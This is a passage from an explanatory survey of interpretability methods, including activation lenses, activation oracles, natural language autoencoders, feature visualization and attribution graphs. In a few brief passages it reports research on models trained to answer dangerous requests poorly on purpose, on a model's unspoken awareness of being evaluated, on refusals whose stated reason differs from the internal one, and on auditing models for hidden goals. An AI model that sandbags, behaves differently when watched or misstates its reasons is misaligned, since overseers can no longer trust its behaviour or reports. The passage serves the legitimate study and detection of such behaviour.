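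The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The basic J-lens is also limited to concepts that fit into one token, so it has no single entry for a phrase such as "Golden Gate Bridge". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends it to phrases. The method generates candidate phrases from the source text and a first-token clue, computes a direction for each candidate, and compares the directions with the activation. Because the source text helps to choose the candidates, the researchers also check that the ranking changes when they keep the candidates fixed and swap in a different activation.

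*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one of the measures. With the J-lens, the right answer ranked 11,184th at the earliest layer and reached single digits only at the last. The author fitted the lens on 30 and then 150 sequences, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000, and GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude. The result is therefore weak evidence about Claude, but it shows that the J-lens isn't a safe replacement for the logit lens on every model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the J-lens will be a "useful (but limited)" tool for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

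Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) traced part of the noise to token positions with unreliable derivatives, which distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations and computes a Jacobian for each group. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad ones, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, J++ more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model was using. It still produces one matrix per layer, so J-lens users can switch to it easily.

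### Putting an activation into a prompt

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. If "Russian" and "user" both rank highly, the user may be Russian or may be asking about Russia. Language models can write sentences that express the difference, so several groups have tried giving a language model an activation as if it were part of a text.

Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues' framework, does this without any training. The researchers run the target model on a source prompt and save one activation. They then run a model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replace the placeholder's vector with the saved activation at a chosen layer, and let the model continue. The second prompt determines what they learn. With "Tell me facts about X", they can see whether the model has identified which entity a name refers to, and with "The capital of X is", whether a country's capital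 can be recovered from the country's activation. Another prompt contains several words, each repeated, which makes the model more likely to name whatever the activation represents.

Patchscopes traced the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers of a model. Descriptions from early layers were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and those from still later layers were about Alexander the Great. This fits the account of attention in which information from earlier tokens arrives gradually. On twelve tasks about facts and common sense, Patchscopes clearly beat linear probes on six and did about as well on five, although only the probes had training examples.

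Some of the output may come from the model that reads the activation. Suppose a researcher takes the activation for "France" from one prompt, inserts it in place of X in a second prompt, "The capital of X is", and gets "Paris". The activation may contain the capital, or it may contain only the country, with the reading model's remaining layers supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The activation is the only thing carried over from the first prompt, but their method shows only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later layers.

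Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. Their usual prompt has five placeholders in the user's message and begins the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At the model's third layer, they replace all five placeholders with the activation being explained. The model then summarizes a message that consists only of that activation. Most of their experiments used Llama 2 70B.

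They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If it wrote "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might contain the whole idea or only "Mount Everest". They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word, with the activation inserted) − P(word, without it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the description. In a hypothetical example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.69. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.83, for a score of only 0.02. The earlier words already make "attraction" likely, so its appearance is not evidence about the activation.

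In a test with text adventures, Chen and colleagues asked the model whether an object was in one state or its opposite, such as open or closed, and it chose correctly 60–80% of the time. This matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 60% is only a modest success.

### Training a reader on questions and answers

A model that hasn't been trained to read activations has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it may not be able to use one. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target model a known property, such as a persona, and then writes a question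 and answer about that property. The researchers run the target model on the prompt, record its activations, and train a second model to answer the question from those activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one training example. A user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, the assistant agrees, and the user invites it to share a thought-provoking idea. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The researchers know the answer because an instruction in the conversation determines it. They cannot write such examples for states they don't know how to produce, so a reader trained this way has to generalise when an auditor asks about something new.

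Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve this generalisation with more varied data. They call a model that can answer any question about an activation an activation oracle. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks after the layer number are the placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the vector h at the placeholder:

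h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, differences between two activations, and SAE feature directions without a separate adjustment for each. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector, but when Karvonen and colleagues did this, activations grew too large during training.

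The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Conversations in which the assistant has instructions to play a role or obey a restriction | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | Seven existing datasets, with texts such as film reviews and factual claims | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
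| Context prediction | Web text and conversations | Write the 1–20 tokens just before or after the activations |

Context prediction needs no written answers, so researchers can produce unlimited training examples from any text. They take activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model. Training changes only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, so it took only 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The oracle can also read activations from modified versions of the target model, which is useful to an auditor who suspects that further training has given a model a hidden goal.

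Context prediction has a drawback that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. Much of the training rewards the oracle for recovering nearby tokens, so it can answer a question by inferring the surrounding text and paraphrasing it. An auditor who could already read that text learns little from the answer.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced the web text in this task with text that the target model wrote. The idea was that a model's activations should contain more information about what it will write than about how someone else's web page continues. The oracle's score on a set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. The gain appeared across three training runs but is small.

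### A narrow channel, and one reader for many models

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing a bottleneck between the activation and the model that answers questions about it. An encoder measures how strongly the activation extends along each of 32,768 directions, each standing for one concept, and keeps only the 16 strongest. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives only those 16 concepts per token, together with a question.

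The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. They split each 48-token passage into three equal pieces and run the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the first two. The encoder passes concepts from the middle piece to the decoder, which uses them to predict the last piece. Because the two are trained together, the encoder learns to pass on whatever helps predict the text that follows. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is employed. They train on 78 such attributes and test on two held-out ones, gender and age.

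Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its concepts can't be tailored to the question. The decoder has no access to the activation, so someone who doubts an answer can inspect the concepts behind it. In one type of case, the target model refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as the reason, while the decoder gave legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that concepts with labels about liability were active, although they call such applications speculative. The concepts may also be hard to interpret. When the decoder had to recognise that the target model assumed a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. The concepts' labels came from the automated methods described earlier and share those methods' weaknesses.

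After enough training on web text, the decoder answered the gender and age questions about as accurately through its narrow channel as a LatentQA reader did with access to the entire activation. The channel did reduce accuracy on some more complex tasks.

LatentQA readers, activation oracles and concept decoders normally read activations from the model they were initialized from, or a closely related one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) lets one reader read activations from unrelated models. A small network called an adapter converts an activation from the target model into a series of vectors, which the reader processes in place of the embeddings that normally represent its input tokens. Each layer of each target model needs its own adapter.

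In the first stage of training, the reader stays fixed while the adapter learns from 469,000 texts to make the reader reproduce the text that led to the activation. In the second stage, the adapter and reader train together on 950,000 questions and answers about facts, topics and categories, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. The texts have at most 64 tokens. Researchers can then add another target model by keeping the reader fixed and training only a new adapter.

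The researchers compared the methods on activations from Qwen3-4B. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, and higher is better.

| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, reader trained on Qwen3-4B activations | 0.344 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, reader trained on Llama activations, new adapter only | 0.347 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 |
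| Activation oracle | 0.234 |
| Patchscopes | −0.190 |
| SelfIE | −0.199 |

The reader that learned from Llama did as well as the one that learned from Qwen, so the skill of answering questions about activations seems to transfer between models. The large gap between trained and untrained readers is harder to interpret, because scores based on a reference answer depend on style as well as content, and the untrained readers had no chance to learn the style.

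### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training a reader on questions requires known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, does not need them because it checks the text against the activation itself. A verbalizer writes a description of the activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, so a description that identifies the activation can count as good even if parts of it are false.

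The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to act as a meticulous AI researcher and write four or five snippets of text describing a vector. A special token in the prompt marks where the vector belongs. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. In the open models they studied, the best constant made the inserted vector much longer than a normal word embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change and reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, up to about 500 tokens.

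The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target model, with only the first 20 layers if the activation came from layer 20. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, which presents the description as a text to summarise, and the researchers take the layer-20 activation at the prompt's last token. This vector comes from reading a description, while the original came from reading the source text, and Šekrst and Geld explain that the two lie in different regions of the same space. A learned affine map, which multiplies the new vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset, moves it into the original's region.

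Training aims to make the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ as small as possible. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

error = average of |h − ĥ|²

FVE = 1 − error / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

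The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, which makes the error easy to picture. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, scale both vectors to the same length and show that the error then depends only on the angle between them. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine of the angle). Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for every activation, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The error is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the average squared distance between an activation and h̄ is 0.8, then

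FVE = 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75

If the activations were more alike, with an average squared distance of 0.5, the same angle would give an FVE of 0.6. Two NLAs can therefore have different FVEs even though their reconstructions are equally close to the originals, which makes FVE awkward for comparing models or layers.

### How the two halves learn

Training from plain copies of the target model was unstable because the verbalizer had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word embedding and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a warm start. They cut off web-like texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to write the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from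 the analysis. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The warm start also influences what an NLA's explanations cover. The researchers asked Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would most need for predicting the next token, ending with the role of the last token, rather than to write a plain summary. For a text on Korean history that broke off in the middle of a dynasty's name, Claude's analysis included the formal tone, the sequence of events and the need to complete the name. NLAs keep this style through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the procedure inevitably introduces unknown biases, and that they didn't study these carefully.

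The main stage of training no longer uses written analyses. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like the description with an error of 0.2 and less likely to write text like the one with 0.4. This is reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. Ordinary training can't adjust the verbalizer through the reconstructor, because such training relies on a chain of smooth calculations, and the verbalizer's choice of words breaks that chain.

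The reconstructor has no such break, so the researchers train it by regression, adjusting its weights slightly after each batch to bring its output closer to the original activations. Both halves change at the same time, and the reconstructor gradually adapts to the verbalizer's way of writing.

This arrangement could produce a private code. The reconstruction error would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote meaningless strings that the reconstructor had learned to decode, and in some early runs without a warm start the text did become garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers discourage this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. According to Šekrst and Geld, it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the warm start. If the verbalizer gave "rabbit"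 and "carrot" 50% each after the warm start and now gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty for that token is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

before the researchers multiply it by a constant. It would be 0 if the probabilities hadn't changed. The penalty keeps the text close to Claude's style, but it has no way of detecting whether a readable sentence is true. Writing quality still declined steadily during training.

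The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, which was half chat and half web text.

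Training an NLA takes much more compute than training an oracle. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle in 90 GPU-hours, on somewhat newer GPUs, for a target model more than twice that size. Using an NLA is slow because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Each of their NLAs also reads only one layer, although multilayer versions now exist.

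Their first example is the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described humorous children's verse, probably about a greedy rabbit, before the model had written anything about a rabbit. The description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. These confabulations are common enough that the researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) introduces another training method meant to reduce them.

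The verbalizer could in principle achieve a good reconstruction by copying the source text. The training texts are longer than its limit of about 500 tokens, so it can't copy them in full, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences from them.

While Anthropic was developing NLAs, Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, which he described in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. He trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor using a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. He was more sceptical of the results than Anthropic. He found the descriptions often plausible but "very lossy", and usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation. His paper was an interim report on early experiments, and Anthropic trained its version on much larger models. Even so, his criticism resembles the complaint about text inversion in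 activation oracles.

### Asking a question or reading a description

Researchers can ask an oracle about a specific subject. For example, an auditor who wants to know which language a model has inferred the user speaks can ask the oracle about hundreds of activations and count the short answers. An NLA's description may cover the tone, the format and the next few words without mentioning the language. This omission is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the verbalizer's 500 tokens go mainly to whatever helps reconstruction most.

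An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask about this, and if they had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it could have answered yes just because the question made that answer plausible. They therefore give more weight to a claim that appears in a description without a question suggesting it. This reasoning is persuasive, but NLAs also get some cues. Although their prompt is neutral, the warm start trained them to mention certain kinds of things.

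When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One test used models that deliberately gave poor answers to dangerous requests. The researchers could ask why the assistant had answered as it did, or whether it had done so out of ethical concern, but the second question contains the likely answer. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those of NLAs because the oracle's inventions fitted the question.

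Some of these effects are easy to correct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a model took its situation to be an evaluation or a real deployment. Oracles may favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the results. In an invented example, the oracle might favour "evaluation" by 1.5 points when that word comes last and "deployment" by 0.5 points when the order is reversed, which averages to 0.5 points for "evaluation". Averaging removes the order effect, but the oracle still has to choose one of the two answers even if the activation contains no information about either.

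The oracle's own knowledge is harder to remove. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that an oracle is a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer without relying on the activation. It also found that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when asked for more.

Researchers can also direct an NLA without asking it anything, by choosing which vector to give it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four models, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the right word when the activations came from the words' own positions, and they almost never contained the subtracted word.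 Some descriptions might have been right only because "woman" can suggest "queen" by itself. When the researchers kept only the analogies in which the activation for the word in the role of "woman" never produced the answer on its own, the rate was still 77–82%. The same method works for the difference between a model's activations before and after further training, so an auditor can focus on what has changed without suggesting an answer.

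Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches by training NLA verbalizers to answer questions, using the data of Pan and colleagues. The resulting oracles did better than one made by training the original model directly on question answering. However, more reinforcement learning beforehand didn't reliably help, and verbalizers that had only been through the warm start sometimes did best. A simpler preparation, training the model to write out the tokens just before an activation, was often as good and needed less computing power. But after two or three million training sequences of this kind, the oracles sometimes produced a reconstruction of the preceding text instead of an answer.

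## Pictures and diagrams of a model's insides

Labels and verbalizers describe a model's internal state in words. Researchers can also make a picture of what a unit in an image model responds to, or draw a diagram of the steps a language model takes between a prompt and one word of its answer.

### Making a picture for one unit

Feature visualization creates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with random noise, run it through the network and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit. They adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises its activity, then repeat. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps. In its simplest form, the method looks for the image x that maximises

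a(x) − λ × R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activity, R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is a regulariser, which is anything that steers the search towards natural images. Without a regulariser, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but never occurs in photographs.

One common penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a unit's activity is (3 × first) − second. A sharp edge, (1, 0), gives the highest activity, 3. If we subtract a penalty of 2 × (first − second)², the edge scores only 3 − 2 = 1, and the highest-scoring image becomes (1, 0.75), with 2.25 − 0.125 = 2.125. The penalty has removed most of the edge from the picture, although the unit responds most strongly to a sharp edge.

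Researchers can also regularise the image by shifting, rotating and resizing it slightly at random before each step, which biases the result towards patterns that survive these changes. Another method is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or the generator. Verbalizers have a similar problem, because some of their text may come from their training rather than the activation.

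Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most is simpler than creating images optimised to activate it. Olah and colleagues prefer to create images because photographs also contain things that merely accompany whatever the unit responds to. However, a single optimised image may show only one of several things that activate a unit. One image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers created several images at once, optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

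### What the picture can guarantee

The synthetic pictures made by feature visualization are meant to explain how a network processes ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes both kinds of image in a similar way. They used units in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 because each one stands for a known class, such as cats. At every layer, they compared the activations from photographs of a class with those from the synthetic picture for that class.

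Geirhos and colleagues scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class average 1 and two photographs of different classes average 0. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, so a synthetic cat picture was about as similar to a cat photograph there as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose in the last third, but they point out that similar activations near the end can still result from different processing earlier.

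They also prove a limit on how well a user can predict a unit's activity from the images that activate it most and least. Suppose the unit's activities for those two images are 1 and 0. A user who guesses 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. If the user knows nothing else about the unit except that it is part of a neural network, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

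The reason is that very different units can have the same two extremes. One unit might be close to 1 for almost every image and drop to 0 only near the second picture, while another might be close to 0 for almost every image and rise to 1 only near the first. Both units have the same pictures, so the user can't tell whether the activity on a new photograph will be closer to 1 or to 0. Users can predict reliably if the function is very simple, such as a straight-line function of a single number, but even knowing that it is convex (bowl-shaped) is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can make its pictures misleading while barely changing its answers on ordinary photographs.

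The theorem concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often pictures of units in trained networks are misleading. The comparison with photographs is better evidence about real networks, but it covers only last-layer units in one model.

The 2017 argument by Olah and colleagues is also a partial defence. If a picture isolates what activates a unit, it should leave out the sofas and lawns that appear in cat photographs, so we should expect the model to process the two somewhat differently. This explains the difference in the early layers better than in the middle ones, which respond to parts of objects that a good cat picture should contain. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues call the pictures useful for exploration and recommend combining them with real examples.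 They object to using the pictures as confirmation, and their evidence on that point is convincing.

### Maps of many activations

Units work in combination, so pictures of single units give a poor overview of a network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a map of the combinations that occur most often. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one activation from a random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the activations on a flat surface, with similar ones close together. They then divided the surface into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualization to make a picture of each average.

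In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then to legs and feet on the ground, and then to beaches and water. The researchers could also highlight the cells that contributed to one answer. For "fireboat", these showed windows, cranes and water. The atlas also helped explain an odd mistake in which a picture of a baseball could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

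Flattening distorts distances. The activations in such a layer may have 512 dimensions, enough for 513 points that are all equally far apart, while a flat map can hold only three such points. If four equally different concepts end up at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the diagonals are 1.41, so two of the pairs look less closely related than the others. UMAP preserves some of the local structure, so close neighbours are more informative than the distance between remote regions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that a smooth path on the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original space.

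Each picture in the atlas shows the average of the activations in a cell, so if a cell contains two kinds of activation, its picture may represent neither. The atlas also shows only activations that occurred in the sample of photographs, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

Researchers can make similar maps of SAE features by giving the algorithm each feature's direction instead of a set of activations. These maps have the same distortions, so readers should check the angle between two neighbouring features' original directions before concluding that the features are related.

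### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output. A map shows which activations are similar, but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version of the graph that most later work uses, and its companion paper applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

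The first step is to train a readable replacement for the model's feed-forward parts. An SAE reproduces an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward part and predicts its output, using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

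a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = sum of D(l′→l) · a(l′), for all layers l′ up to l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of the feed-forward part. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

Letting one feature write to many layers makes the graph shorter. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the shorter graph can't show. If the model works this way, the shorter graph is less faithful.

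The replacement only roughly matches the model. In a small 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the replacement for Haiku had 30 million features.

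To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add the difference between the real and predicted outputs as error nodes and copy the attention patterns (how much each token draws from each earlier one) from the real model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The correction guarantees this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

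With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly supplies "Austin" when it has to finish a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" has three inputs:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Influence | Share |
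|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Error node | | | 0.8 | 20% |

The influences in the graph add up to the feature's total input of 4.0, but a fifth of that input comes from a node that nobody can interpret.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They convert the absolute size of each input into a share, as in the last column, and multiply the shares along each path. If a "Dallas" feature provides 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 50% of the input to saying "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" through that path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They add up all the paths from each node to the output and remove the nodes with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. A completeness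 score measures how much of the important input comes from the features shown. In one example, pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70.

Finally, people read each feature's top examples, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into named boxes, called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Experiments that suppressed or swapped supernodes supported the main steps.

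Grouping is necessary because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve. Grouping also involves a lot of judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the researchers put a feature in the group for Jordan and other celebrities even though it was more active on the word "synergy", because its response to Jordan was what mattered for that prompt. A reader who sees only the finished boxes cannot see these decisions.

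### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes can hide the important part of a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also normally show only active features. If a model answers a question because its "can't answer" features were suppressed, those features will be missing from the graph unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them.

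Fixed attention patterns are a more general problem. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show why the model attended to that option. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provided part of the explanation. The attention score between two tokens depends on the product of their residual streams. If researchers write each stream as a sum of SAE features, they can divide the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. For the question about the war, the important pairs involved features for correct answers.

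To make this addition, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, so influence through the feed-forward parts is no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. Their method also doesn't automatically find why a token received less attention than its competitors.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs against the real model by changing features and measuring the results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the real model had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the differences grew considerably over later layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

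Even with these checks, many graphs aren't informative. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes. Their paper is good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but it can't show how common they are. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

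### Automatic grouping and summaries

Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Human experts also derived the final diagrams in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to a model that takes both pictures and text. Several groups have now automated this step for language models.

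*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the simplest approach. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labels each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes, then sorts the labels into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state.

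The researchers also compared the pipeline's groups with groups made by people in 15 graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a model read a description of a group and had to pick the feature that belonged to it from ten feature labels. It was right 83% of the time for the pipeline's groups, when the pipeline used the 100 most influential features, and 67% for the human groups. This test favours the pipeline because it had formed its groups from such labels, while people also consider a feature's role in the graph. In another test, which involved recognising texts that activated the group, both kinds of group scored about 82%. The pipeline does not use the position of each feature or the connections between features, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model added numbers.

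*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the connections. The system groups neurons that draw on the same input words and push the model towards the same outputs. One language model then describes each group's inputs and outputs, another scores the descriptions by simulation, and a third writes a summary. For eight groups that people had already chosen in a Dallas graph, the system's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. Its descriptions of outputs scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison involved only one expert, and the system could choose the best of 20 attempts.

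A good score for a description doesn't prove that the group affects what the model does. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) address this with fixed rules and a test on the model itself. They measure each feature's activity on a few extra prompts with varied wording. One feature seemed to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt, but across the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as" just before the word "capital". The rules therefore classify it as a feature for saying "capital".

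The researchers then suppressed the groups of features for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched answers. It switched to Austin for 40 of 49 other states with the automatic groups, 38 with human groups and none with random features. The automatic method had grouped 458 features in the Dallas graph, compared with 21 in the human diagram. But the number of features alone doesn't explain the result, because amplifying other highly influential features worked for at most 6 states. The success rate also varied by subject, from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters' first names.

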